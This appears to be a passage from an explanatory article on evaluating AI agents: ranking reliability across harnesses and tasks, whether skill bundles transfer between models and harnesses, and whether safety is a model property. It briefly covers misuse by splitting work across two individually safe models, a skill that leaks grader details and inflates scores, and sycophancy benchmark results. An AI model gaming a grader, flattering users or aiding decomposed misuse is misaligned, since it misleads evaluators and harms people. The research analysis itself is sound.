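where $\sigma_H^2$ is the variance in the general quality of the harnesses and $\sigma_{HT}^2$ comes from harnesses that suit particular tasks.

Variance from the fit between model and harness, $\sigma_{MH}^2$, is noise in a ranking of models but signal in a ranking of whole systems. Suppose model A does well in harness 1 because the harness describes its tools in a way that happens to suit A. A company that buys the two together keeps this advantage, so it should count when ranking systems. Someone who runs A in another harness loses the advantage, so it is an error in a ranking of models.

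Suppose that $\sigma_M^2$, $\sigma_{MH}^2$ and $\sigma_{MT}^2$ are all 1, and that $\sigma_e^2$ is 3.29. Hardy and colleagues measure performance in log-odds, and 3.29 (or $\pi^2/3$) is the variance that the formula assigns on that scale to the chance involved in passing or failing a single attempt. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, the reliability of the model ranking is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{50} + \frac{3.29}{100}} = \frac{1}{1.553} \approx 0.64.$$

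The fit between model and harness accounts for 0.5 of the 0.553 units of noise, and more tasks can't reduce it:

| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability of model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.78 |

An evaluator limited to 100 runs per model does better with 25 tasks in four harnesses than with 50 tasks in two. However, the extra harnesses take engineering time, which is not included in the table.

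The reliability of the system ranking also depends on $\sigma_H^2$ and $\sigma_{HT}^2$. If both are 1, 50 tasks give a reliability of 3/(3 + 5.29/50), or 0.97. The same 50 tasks in the same two harnesses therefore rank about 94% of pairs of systems correctly, but only about 80% of pairs of models.

### Nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from 29,923 runs on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The runs include 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model.

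| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
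| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The reliability of the system rankings is between 0.935 and 0.994, so new tasks of the same kind would hardly change the order of the systems. The reliability of the model rankings ranges from 0.148 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.841 on CORE-Bench Hard. Assuming normality, Online-Mind2Web puts about 63% of pairs of models in the right order, which isn't much better than guessing, and CORE-Bench Hard puts about 87% in the right order.

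The number of tasks doesn't explain the difference. Online-Mind2Web, which tests browsing on live websites, has 300 tasks, and CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce results from scientific papers, has 45. Even unlimited tasks would add little to the reliability of a model ranking. The largest gain would be about 0.10, on τ-bench Airline.

Adding harnesses should help much more. The published figures fit the formula only if $n_H = 1$, so they appear to describe a ranking made in a single harness. For GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and reading files, the formula then implies a ceiling of 0.33 with one harness and 0.66 with four.

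These estimates are rough, because each benchmark has only two or three harnesses for estimating the fit between model and harness. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how well two harnesses' rankings of the models would agree. For Online-Mind2Web the estimate is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, so the rankings might agree moderately well or not at all. For CORE-Bench Hard it is 0.852, with an interval from 0.631 to 0.947. The difference between the two benchmarks is fairly convincing, though the exact values are uncertain.

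The harnesses were not a random sample either. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, a study of how people rate creativity, treats its raters as a random sample of interchangeable raters. That assumption is less plausible for harnesses, because most of the nine benchmarks pair a general-purpose harness with one built for that benchmark. Companies choosing between two good specialised harnesses may find that the same model scores higher on both more often than it does in these pairs.

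Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. If the variance between models in the worked example were 0.25 instead of 1, the reliability of the model ranking would fall from 0.64 to 0.31, even with the same tasks and harnesses. The system ranking would still have a reliability of 0.96. A benchmark that easily separated several generations of models may therefore be unable to rank this year's three best models.

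A reliable ranking doesn't guarantee reliable scores. If one harness takes 20 points off every model's score, the order stays the same, but a model may drop below a threshold that a company or regulator has set. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that the scores' reliability was near zero on several. They conclude that none of the nine supports reliable absolute scores for models. Even a perfectly reliable score can measure the wrong thing. The original scorer in Zhang and colleagues' trade benchmark gave 0.987 both to a correct set of records and to an invented one.

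### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

A model may also be better suited to some benchmarks than others, which matters when ranking models on agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues estimate that drawing a fixed number of tasks from all nine benchmarks, instead of from just one, raises the reliability of such a ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

We can roughly reproduce this from their variances. The lasting differences between models have a variance of about 0.61. The fit between models and benchmarks adds 0.27 of noise, the fit between models and harnesses adds 0.13, and the fit specific to each combination of model, harness and benchmark adds 0.30. With one benchmark and one harness, the reliability is 0.61/1.31, or 0.47. With nine benchmarks and still one harness, the 0.27 and the 0.30 each shrink to a ninth, and the reliability rises to 0.76. Noise from individual tasks lowers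 both figures slightly. The largest remaining source of noise is then the fit between models and harnesses, which adding benchmarks can't reduce.

Pooling can also save money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. But small samples are less dependable for identifying the top model. When they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but the same model came first only 83% of the time.

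The pooled estimates agreed with rankings from four other benchmarks better than simple average scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the advantage wasn't statistically clear on any single benchmark. The analysis also relies heavily on one general-purpose harness, the only one that ran on eight of the nine benchmarks. Eleven of the 13 harnesses ran on just one benchmark.

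Pooling helps only if the evaluator wants to know about general ability. The refund shop has no reason to care how a model does at competitive programming, and a pooled ranking could hide that one model is unusually good at customer service.

### How long a system's score lasts

The system is the better unit for the shop's own purchase. A ranking of systems needs no extra harnesses, becomes reliable with a moderate number of tasks, and includes any advantage from a good fit between model and harness.

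The drawback is that the result applies only to the build that was tested. Suppose the shop updates its model, prompt, harness and refunds folder every eight weeks each, with the updates evenly spaced. Some part of the system then changes every two weeks. Many updates will make no difference, but you can't tell which ones from the old score. METR had tried Claude Code and Codex with several earlier models and seen no major improvement over its own harnesses. It tested them again in 2026 with newer versions, and it expects to keep repeating the comparison as new models appear.

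A system's score is also weak evidence of how other builds will perform. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers only 209 of the 702 possible pairs of its models and harnesses. An additive formula like the one from Ge and colleagues can estimate some of the missing scores, but it leaves out how well a particular model and harness work together, which is the part most likely to surprise a buyer.

A model's average over several harnesses is more useful to people with other builds and remains relevant after a harness update. However, it takes more work to measure and may not match the score of any actual product. A competitor that reads that model A handles 62% of refunds in harness 1 and installs it in harness 2 will get 40%. A's average of 50% would have been a better forecast, though still ten points too high, and would have steered the competitor towards model B.

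## Is a skill bundle a better unit than a prompt or a model?

The competitor that installed model A in harness 2 might also ask for a copy of the shop's refunds folder, which will work in any harness that supports the format. If the shop's score rose by 15 points when it added the folder, both companies will want to know whether the folder would raise anyone else's score as much.

### How an agent loads a skill

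Skill bundles, or skills, work in broadly the same way in Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

1. When a session starts, the harness scans its skill directories and puts the name and short description of each skill into the context.
2. The model decides from the descriptions whether any skill applies to the task, and if so asks to open it.
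3. The harness loads the body of that skill's SKILL.md into the context, where the model reads it like any other instructions.
4. The model opens the skill's reference files and runs its scripts as it needs them.

This keeps long instructions out of the context until a task needs them, but a good skill can still fail at several points. The model may overlook the description, open a different skill, or read the right one and ignore part of it. The harness determines which directories it searches for skills, how the descriptions appear and how many of them fit. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, adds that descriptions can change an agent's behaviour even if it never opens a skill, because they are already in the context.

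### A part that anyone can remove

The reasons for treating a skill as the unit are mostly practical. People can name, version and reuse a skill, and they can delete its folder without changing the model, the harness or the system prompt. This makes it well suited to a swap test, which compares runs with and without the skill. The same test can't be done by deleting the model, because the agent needs a model to run. Someone could delete one rule from a long system prompt, but other rules may refer to it.

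The case against using a skill bundle as the unit is that a skill's text does nothing until a model reads it. A test of a skill compares two complete agents, one with the skill and one without, so the result depends on what the agent would have done without it. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a test of skills for software work, concludes that a skill's usefulness is a marginal effect relative to the default behaviour of an agent and model, rather than a property of the skill. If model A already checks the balance on a gift card before issuing a refund, an instruction to check it adds nothing.

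Scripts are a partial exception. The shop's script for calculating the refundable amount gives the same answer for the same order whichever model calls it, so the shop can test the script alone, like any other software. The shop still has to test the agent to find out whether it runs the script and gives it the right order number.

As with prompts, a skill's gain could be stable across agents even though the skill and the rest of the agent produce the result together. If a skill added about 15 points to every agent, the shop could fairly advertise that figure.

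### Eighteen configurations

The largest test of this kind comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*. Its latest version has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and each task comes with skills that people selected for it. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness, with and without the skills, three times per task. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, or by 16.6 points. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Here are seven of them, with gains calculated before rounding:

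| Harness | Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | +25.7 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 48.2 | +7.1 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | +4.1 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 60.8 | +24.8 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 52.8 | +19.0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 61.2 | +18.2 |
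| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1 | 53.1 | +11.1 |

Li and colleagues report results for each pair of model and harness because the harness finds the skills, presents them and runs their scripts. The same skills raised Opus 4.7's score by 7 points more in Claude Code than in OpenHands, although its scores without skills were almost equal. The effect of skills also depends on the model. In OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash beats GLM 5.1 by 8 points without skills and loses by 10 points with them. Because the ranking reverses, no change of scale would remove the interaction between model and skills, though picking this pair from a long table probably exaggerates the size of that interaction.

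The average gain of 16.6 points is still a useful first guess. The gains have a standard deviation of 6 points. If we split the variation among all 36 scores as we did for the shop's four, differences between configurations account for about 56%, the skills for 39%, and the interaction between the two for 5%.

It is harder to predict which agents will gain most. Across six configurations, *SkillAudit* (2026) found a correlation of −0.90 between an agent's pass rate without skills and its gain, which would make sense if strong agents have less room to improve. But across the 18 configurations in SkillsBench, the correlation is about zero, partly because the weakest model gained least. The gain can also depend on the harness. On SkillAudit's office tasks, skills raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate by 42.5 points in Claude Code and by 11.8 in OpenCode.

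The figure of 16.6 points was measured under favourable conditions, because someone who knew each task had already picked the skills, and the reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The figure also applies to the skills collectively. Each configuration attempted each task only three times with the skill and three times without it, which is far too few to estimate that skill's value in that configuration.

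Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before starting. The agents did worse than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the skills contained confidently stated mistakes, but the agents never opened others, and writing them took effort away from the task. Self-written skills were therefore no substitute for selected ones, but the size of the loss reflects more than the quality of their text.

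### Thirteen tasks made worse

On 13 of the 87 tasks, the average pass rate fell when agents had the skills. Li and colleagues read pairs of runs and found skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy method, replaced a better default, or led the agent to a solver it couldn't debug. These are plausible ways for a skill to do harm, but the largest fall was only 7.4 points, a difference of four runs out of the 54 on that task in each condition.

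In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed 7,554 public runs from the benchmark, including some configurations outside the 18. They repeatedly shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" within each combination of task and configuration to see what chance alone would produce. Of 83 tasks, 26 had a statistically significant gain and none had a significant loss. If skills had no effect, about 328 combinations would be expected to score lower with the skill than without it, but only 169 did.

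None of this proves that the skills are harmless. Zhang and Long estimate that, with so few runs, the test would usually detect harm only if a skill lowered performance on a task by at least about 24 points. They also used some of the runs to pick the combinations where skills seemed to hurt, then checked those combinations on the remaining runs. The average loss shrank from 56 points to 10. Some combinations are probably harmful, but the published data aren't enough to identify them reliably.

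The audit casts more doubt on some of the largest gains. One task asks for the distance of an earthquake from a plate boundary, and the grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of its own. The skill names the map projection used to calculate that answer, but the task's instructions don't. An ordinary great-circle calculation identifies the same earthquake but gives 3,553 km instead of 3,878 km, and scores zero. The pass rate rose from 5% to 77% with the skill.

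Two other tasks have similar gaps between the instructions and the grading. Together the three tasks contribute 18% of the total gain in Zhang and Long's data, and without them the average gain falls from 18.7 to 16.1 points. Some of their gain may reflect real expertise, because the skills also contain general guidance. But the skills were treated as part of the candidate, and information about how the grader works should have been part of the test conditions instead.

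The condition without skills isn't always free of them either. The benchmark's maintainers checked the opening prompts of 190 OpenHands runs. Most listed 48 built-in skills, including four of the six from the condition without skills. Li and colleagues count these skills as part of the harness, which is reasonable, but it means that "no skills" is a different starting point in OpenHands than in a harness without built-in skills.

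### One document in several agents

A direct way to test whether a gain belongs to a skill is to develop the skill in one agent and move it to another. In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) wrote skills with an automatic method that runs an agent on practice tasks, has a second model propose a few edits to a single skill document, and keeps an edit only if the score rises on a separate set of tasks. They then moved some of the finished documents between harnesses, using GPT-5.5 in each, and some from GPT-5.4 to two smaller models.

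| Tasks | Move | No skill | Moved skill | Skill developed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Codex to Claude Code | 22.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Spreadsheets | Claude Code to Codex | 27.5 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Maths | Codex to Claude Code | 40.8 | 42.4 | 56.5 |
| Maths | Claude Code to Codex | 35.2 | 48.0 | 78.4 |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 |
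| Maths | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 |
| Maths | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 |

The first row is the best evidence so far that a skill can keep its value when moved. The spreadsheet skill moved from Codex to Claude Code did as well as one developed in Claude Code. The maths skill, also moved from Codex to Claude Code, kept only a tenth of the available gain. Every moved skill beat having no skill, but most transferred prompts faced a harder test because they had to beat another prompt.

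GPT-5.5 may have had the same problem with spreadsheets in both commercial harnesses. Without a skill, it solved 41.8% of spreadsheet tasks in Yang and colleagues' simple setup but only 22.1% and 27.5% in the commercial harnesses. The largest gains also came on tasks with strict procedures and answer formats. A skill that corrects a shared problem should transfer well between the two harnesses but might help much less in a harness without that problem.

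For each benchmark, Yang and colleagues also gave seven models the same skill, written by a human expert. They put its text at the start of each model's instructions, so the model didn't have to find it. The expert's skill raised all seven models' scores on questions about scanned documents, by 1 to 43 points, and on spreadsheets, by 6 to 31 points. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it raised GPT-5.5's score by 8.2 points and lowered the scores of the other six models, by as much as 16.4 points.

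So the effect of the expert's skill for scanned documents is consistent in direction but not in size, while the skill for household tasks can't be called good or bad without naming the model. The skills from a third source, which GPT-5.5 wrote in one go from a description of the task, reduced GPT-5.4's score on one set of office questions from 50.0% to 20.4%. This drop is evidence against the idea that longer instructions help whatever they contain, which a critic could suspect because SkillsBench has no control with irrelevant text of the same length.

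### Does the wording matter?

If a skill's gain depended on its exact wording, the unit of analysis would be the skill's text, and every edit would create a new unit. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, tested this on 30 SkillsBench tasks with two models. They rewrote each skill as general principles, as a procedure, as a procedure with one worked example, and as a detailed checklist, while trying to keep its content the same. Each model attempted each task five times in each condition.

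| Condition | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original skill | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| Principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Procedure | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Procedure with example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Every version of the skill raised scores by between 18 and 36 points. Changing the checklist to principles made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's score and raised DeepSeek's by 6.7 points, which could easily be chance. Adding the example changed both scores by about a point.

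With 30 tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 8 to 16 points, so wording could still have a moderate effect. The results still suggest that most of the gain on these tasks comes from information that rewriting preserves. This supports treating a skill as a unit, because the shop can correct a sentence in its refunds folder without assuming that its old test results are useless.

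### Opening a skill and following it

A pass rate can't tell the shop whether a skill failed because the agent never opened it or because the agent opened it and did something else. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, measure the two separately. They wrote 177 tasks for 79 published skills and scored each run on three things. Trigger is whether the agent opened the skill. Compliance ($C$) is the weighted share of the skill's required steps that the agent carried out, and boundary ($B$) is the weighted share of its prohibitions that the agent respected. The combined score is

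$$SU = g\,(0.7\,C + 0.3\,B),$$

where $g$ is 1 if the agent opened the skill and 0 otherwise. The requirements are ones that a strong model doesn't meet without the skill, which keeps ordinary good practice from earning credit.

The best of the 16 combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, scored only 0.613. The table uses four of the eight models to show how the harness changes the result. The middle column for each harness gives compliance only for runs where the agent opened the skill.

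| Model | Claude Code: opened | Compliance | $SU$ | Codex: opened | Compliance | $SU$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.972 | 0.625 | 0.613 | 0.966 | 0.490 | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.940 | 0.638 | 0.597 | 0.881 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.324 | 0.588 | 0.250 | 0.650 | 0.571 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.446 | 0.590 | 0.318 | 0.684 | 0.304 | 0.238 |

In Claude Code, DeepSeek opened the skill in only a third of runs, but then followed it nearly as well as GPT-5.5. A better skill description might help DeepSeek more than better instructions. In Codex, DeepSeek opened skills twice as often. Qwen also opened more skills there than in Claude Code, but followed them much less faithfully. The harness therefore affects both whether an agent opens a skill and how faithfully it follows it.

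In another test in Codex, Han and colleagues put the entire skill into the initial instructions. This mostly helped models that had often failed to open it. When models used the skill, their scores were similar whether they had opened it themselves or received it at the start, so having to find the instructions didn't make them follow the instructions less carefully.

Han and colleagues also conclude that partly following a skill is worse than having none. They compared 779 runs that opened a skill with runs of the same model on the same task without skills. Agents completed less of the task with the skill than without it when $SU$ was below about 0.5, and more when it was above. They may be right, since an agent can commit to an unfamiliar tool and then fail to finish. But an agent that breaks down early for some other reason will also leave both the procedure and the task unfinished. Zhang's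 review describes the general problem that sorting runs by something that happened during them can create a difference even if the skill has no effect.

Agents also have to avoid using a skill when it doesn't apply. On 53 tasks that seemed related to a skill but didn't need its procedure, the models that were best at using skills tended to be worse at not using them. The refunds folder could therefore help with returns but cause problems when a customer only asks about the refund policy.

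### Skills that hide other skills

So far each agent has had only a few skills that suit its task. Real libraries are larger, and adding a skill can reduce the value of the ones already there. Zhang describes a study by Song and Wei, who call this effect skill shadowing. They began with 38 task-model pairs in which every skill had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. Expanding the library to 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 points. About 14 of those points (95% interval 6 to 26) came from changes in which skills the model opened. The other 7 came from worse results with the larger library in the context, though this part of the drop may be chance.

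The fall is probably larger than is typical. Pairs that qualified partly through lucky runs would have done worse the next time in any library, and Zhang points out that the study doesn't state whether it used fresh runs to measure the fall.

An agent can leave a skill unused without using another in its place. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, added 1,000 irrelevant skills to 82 SkillsBench tasks and ran three models. The share of the right skills that the agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs that opened no skill rose from 9% to 52%. The agents rarely opened a wrong skill. When the same models only had to choose skills from the full list, without doing the task, they still picked 73.9% of the right ones.

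Agents missed the right skills mainly because of what the other skills' descriptions said, rather than how long they were. On ten of the tasks, agents opened 18.6% of the right skills when these were listed among the 1,000 others. When Liu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and locations with placeholders of about the same length, this rose to 63.9%. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern in much smaller libraries, where the main effect of adding nine other skills was that agents opened none at all.

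A wrong skill is more likely to take the place of the right one when many skills resemble each other. Liu and colleagues added no duplicates of the right skills, but agents occasionally opened a similar one, such as "pdf-reader" instead of "pdf". *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that giving each skill one similar competitor lowered selection accuracy by 7% to 30% in two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. *Skill++* (2026) includes cases in which a new skill for the plotting library matplotlib replaced the guide that the query needed. When 81 clashing skills were given clearer names, 11 more queries got every skill they needed, while adding a meaningless suffix lowered the number by 1.

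A skill bundle includes its name and description, but their effect depends on which other bundles are installed. If the shop installs a folder called "returns", its refunds folder could become less useful, even without any edits to it.

### None, hand-picked or found in a library

Dong and colleagues designed SkillBuffBench to separate the value of a skill's content from the difficulty of finding it. Every agent attempts each task in three conditions: with no skills, with skills a person picked for the task, and with a whole library that the agent must choose from. The hand-picked score minus the score without skills measures how much the content can help, and the difference between the hand-picked score and the library score measures how much the agent loses by having to search.

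The plan is to run 11 current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in each of four harnesses, to separate differences between models from differences between harnesses. The benchmark has only four tasks so far, all in materials science and biology, and the paper presents the design without results.

Liu and colleagues' experiment has conditions close enough to give a rough answer. These are averages over their three models, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

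| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No skills | 29.2% |
| Only the right skills | 51.6% |
| The right skills and 1,000 others | 38.6% |
| The same library, with a separate selection step first | 51.6% |

The right skills add 22.4 points, but hiding them among 1,000 others removes 13.0 of those points. In the last row, a separate call to the model picks up to five skills before the agent starts work, and this recovers the whole loss. Most of the loss in this experiment therefore comes from how the harness selects skills. An evaluator who attributed it to the skills would be blaming their authors for a problem the harness could fix.

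The hand-picked condition doesn't fully isolate the effect of the content. Even with nothing else installed, the agents opened only about three-quarters of the right skills, so the text might add more than 22.4 points for an agent that always read it. To measure that, an evaluator needs a fourth condition, like Han and colleagues', that puts the full text in the context from the start.

Results with ordinary public skills are less impressive. *Beyond Gain* (2026) reports tests of two Qwen models in two harnesses on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with skills that a program retrieved from a public collection. In 13% of pairs of runs, the agent failed without the skill and succeeded with it. In 4% it succeeded without the skill and failed with it, so the net gain was 9 points. The 4% is not the share of tasks that skills harmed because, as Zhang explains, two identical agents that each succeed half the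 time would show a success followed by a failure in 25% of pairs by chance.

### When a gain is the skill's own

The shop can always say that the refunds folder adds 15 points for its own agent, with model A, this harness and these other skills installed. To call the gain a property of the folder, it needs evidence that the gain persists when the model, harness or other skills change. The expert's skill for scanned documents comes closest, because the same text helped all seven models. But the gains ranged from 1 point to 43, so even there the shop should report a direction and a range, since a single average would be inaccurate for the models at either end.

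The shop should also compare the folder with, for example, a short paragraph containing the same refund rules, not only with an empty directory. If the paragraph works as well as the folder, the information is valuable but packaging it as a folder adds nothing. The shop also has to check whether the folder contains grading details missing from the task, as the earthquake skill did.

On this evidence, a skill is a better unit than a prompt for designing a test, because it is easy to remove, copy and put back. It still depends on the model as much as a prompt does, since its instructions become part of the context as soon as the agent opens it. For someone choosing a model, the model is still the right unit, although the choice may depend on which skills the agent will have, as it did for GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

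The competitor only needs to know whether the folder helps its own agent. It can run that agent on a few hundred past refunds with and without the folder, keeping its usual library installed both times. If the folder makes no difference, the competitor should repeat the test with the folder's full text in the context. A gain in the second test would mean that it needs a better description or a better way of selecting skills, not different refund instructions.

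## Which unit can a safety claim be about?

An agent that handles most refunds correctly may still be unsafe. The shop also needs to know that its agent won't send money to a thief's card or give out another customer's address. Its managers might assume that the developer of model A has already shown this by testing the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that such tests can't settle it because, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that their claim goes too far.

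### The phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is an email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to click a link. A language model can write it persuasively, and nothing in the text is malicious. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the attacker has no need to show the model. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whether a piece of work is harmful often depends on what someone will do with it.
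2. The person making the request decides what the model sees, and can leave that part out.
3. The model therefore can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so any rule it follows will let through some harmful requests or refuse many harmless ones.
4. Defences against misuse should therefore mostly be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

No one in this example has tricked the model into breaking its rules, so better training against such tricks wouldn't help. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology and disinformation. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask ordinary laboratory questions, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

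They apply the argument mainly to deliberate or careless misuse, and less strongly to accidents and bias. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first included sexual images made without consent, but dropped that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who has consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to make its model refuse all requests for nude images, because that blocks far less legitimate work than refusing all requests for emails.

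This correction shows that a model's lack of access to the context doesn't by itself rule out a defence inside the model. How much harmless use the defence would block also matters, and this varies with the kind of misuse.

The argument is also weaker for agents than for chatbots, because an agent that finds the targets, writes the emails and builds the fake login page has the missing context. But an attacker can still divide the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) cites a study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which people could combine two individually safe models to carry out misuse that neither model managed reliably alone. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour monitoring whole accounts, since hundreds of requests reveal more about a user's purpose than one does.

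O'Keefe agrees with many of their points but argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

### Harm, prevention and testing

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The questions are where a harm arises, where someone could prevent it, and what a test result covers. Suppose a thief who knows Mei Davis's order number asks the shop's agent to refund her water bottle to a new card. The harm arises when the software executes the refund. The shop could prevent it by choosing a model that refuses suspicious requests more often, by adding a rule to the policy text, or by making the returns tool reject any card that isn't in her profile. If model A refuses a hundred such requests in a test, the result covers model A with the policy text and harness used in the test.

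Narayanan and Kapoor are right about where the harm from phishing arises, but O'Keefe is also right that changing the model can sometimes prevent harm. Narayanan and Kapoor already concede this in their exceptions. The two sides still disagree about how often changing the model is worthwhile, which has to be settled for each kind of harm. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on the training data, on the model's weights or internal representations, and on the finished system's inputs, outputs and actions, because each kind of control fails in its own way.

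Neither essay settles what a test result covers. A safeguard that is part of a model can still fail in an untested harness. Evidence of danger generalises better than evidence of safety. If a model breaks into a test network in one harness, it has the ability to do so, which is why evaluators search for the harness in which it performs best. If it refuses or fails, the result covers only the configurations tested, unless there is reason to expect the others to behave alike.

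### Six models in three harnesses

Most safety benchmarks put their questions to a bare model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether the scores stay the same when the model answers through a harness. The 2,617 questions came from benchmarks for social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds) and refusing the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench). Six models answered them directly and in three harnesses:

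- ReAct, with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad as its tools
- a critic harness, in which a second call to the same model looks for unsafe or inaccurate statements and the first answer can then be revised
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the results.

Over 60,112 scored answers, the bare models were safe 75.9% of the time, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 percentage points as practically equivalent, and both ReAct and the critic met this standard. The data therefore rule out a large average effect for these two, which a mere failure to find a difference would not do.

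But this is weak evidence that harnesses in general don't affect safety. The ReAct harness called the model a second time only if the model had used a tool, and the model did so in only about a quarter of the ReAct records that Gringras could check. In the rest, it answered in a single call, much as it did without a harness.

The critic's average effect is small because larger effects nearly cancel out. Truthful answers rose by 4.1 points and non-sycophantic answers by 2.1. But accuracy on bias questions where the passage contains the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

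Averaging over models hides just as much. Here is the percentage of non-sycophantic answers from the five models with usable data:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 |

The average barely changes, but Opus drops from first place to third and Llama's score nearly triples. Someone choosing the least sycophantic model would pick Opus based on the direct test but GPT-5.2 based on the map-reduce test.

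Gringras also reports that harness type explains only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark. As with the coding scores, these are shares of the variation among single answers, so the harness's share can be tiny even when one harness lowers the average by 7 points.

### How much of the loss is the question format?

Much of map-reduce's effect is an artefact of the tests' multiple-choice format. BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test all provide answer options, but when the model splits up a question, it usually leaves the options out of the sub-questions. In a sample of monitored runs, 75 of 150 original questions contained recognisable options, while only 8 of 423 sub-questions did. The model therefore answers open questions, and the last step has to fit those answers to the options.

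Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions in both forms to measure the effect of format alone. The table leaves out ten questions about AI, on which the difference was about a point.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
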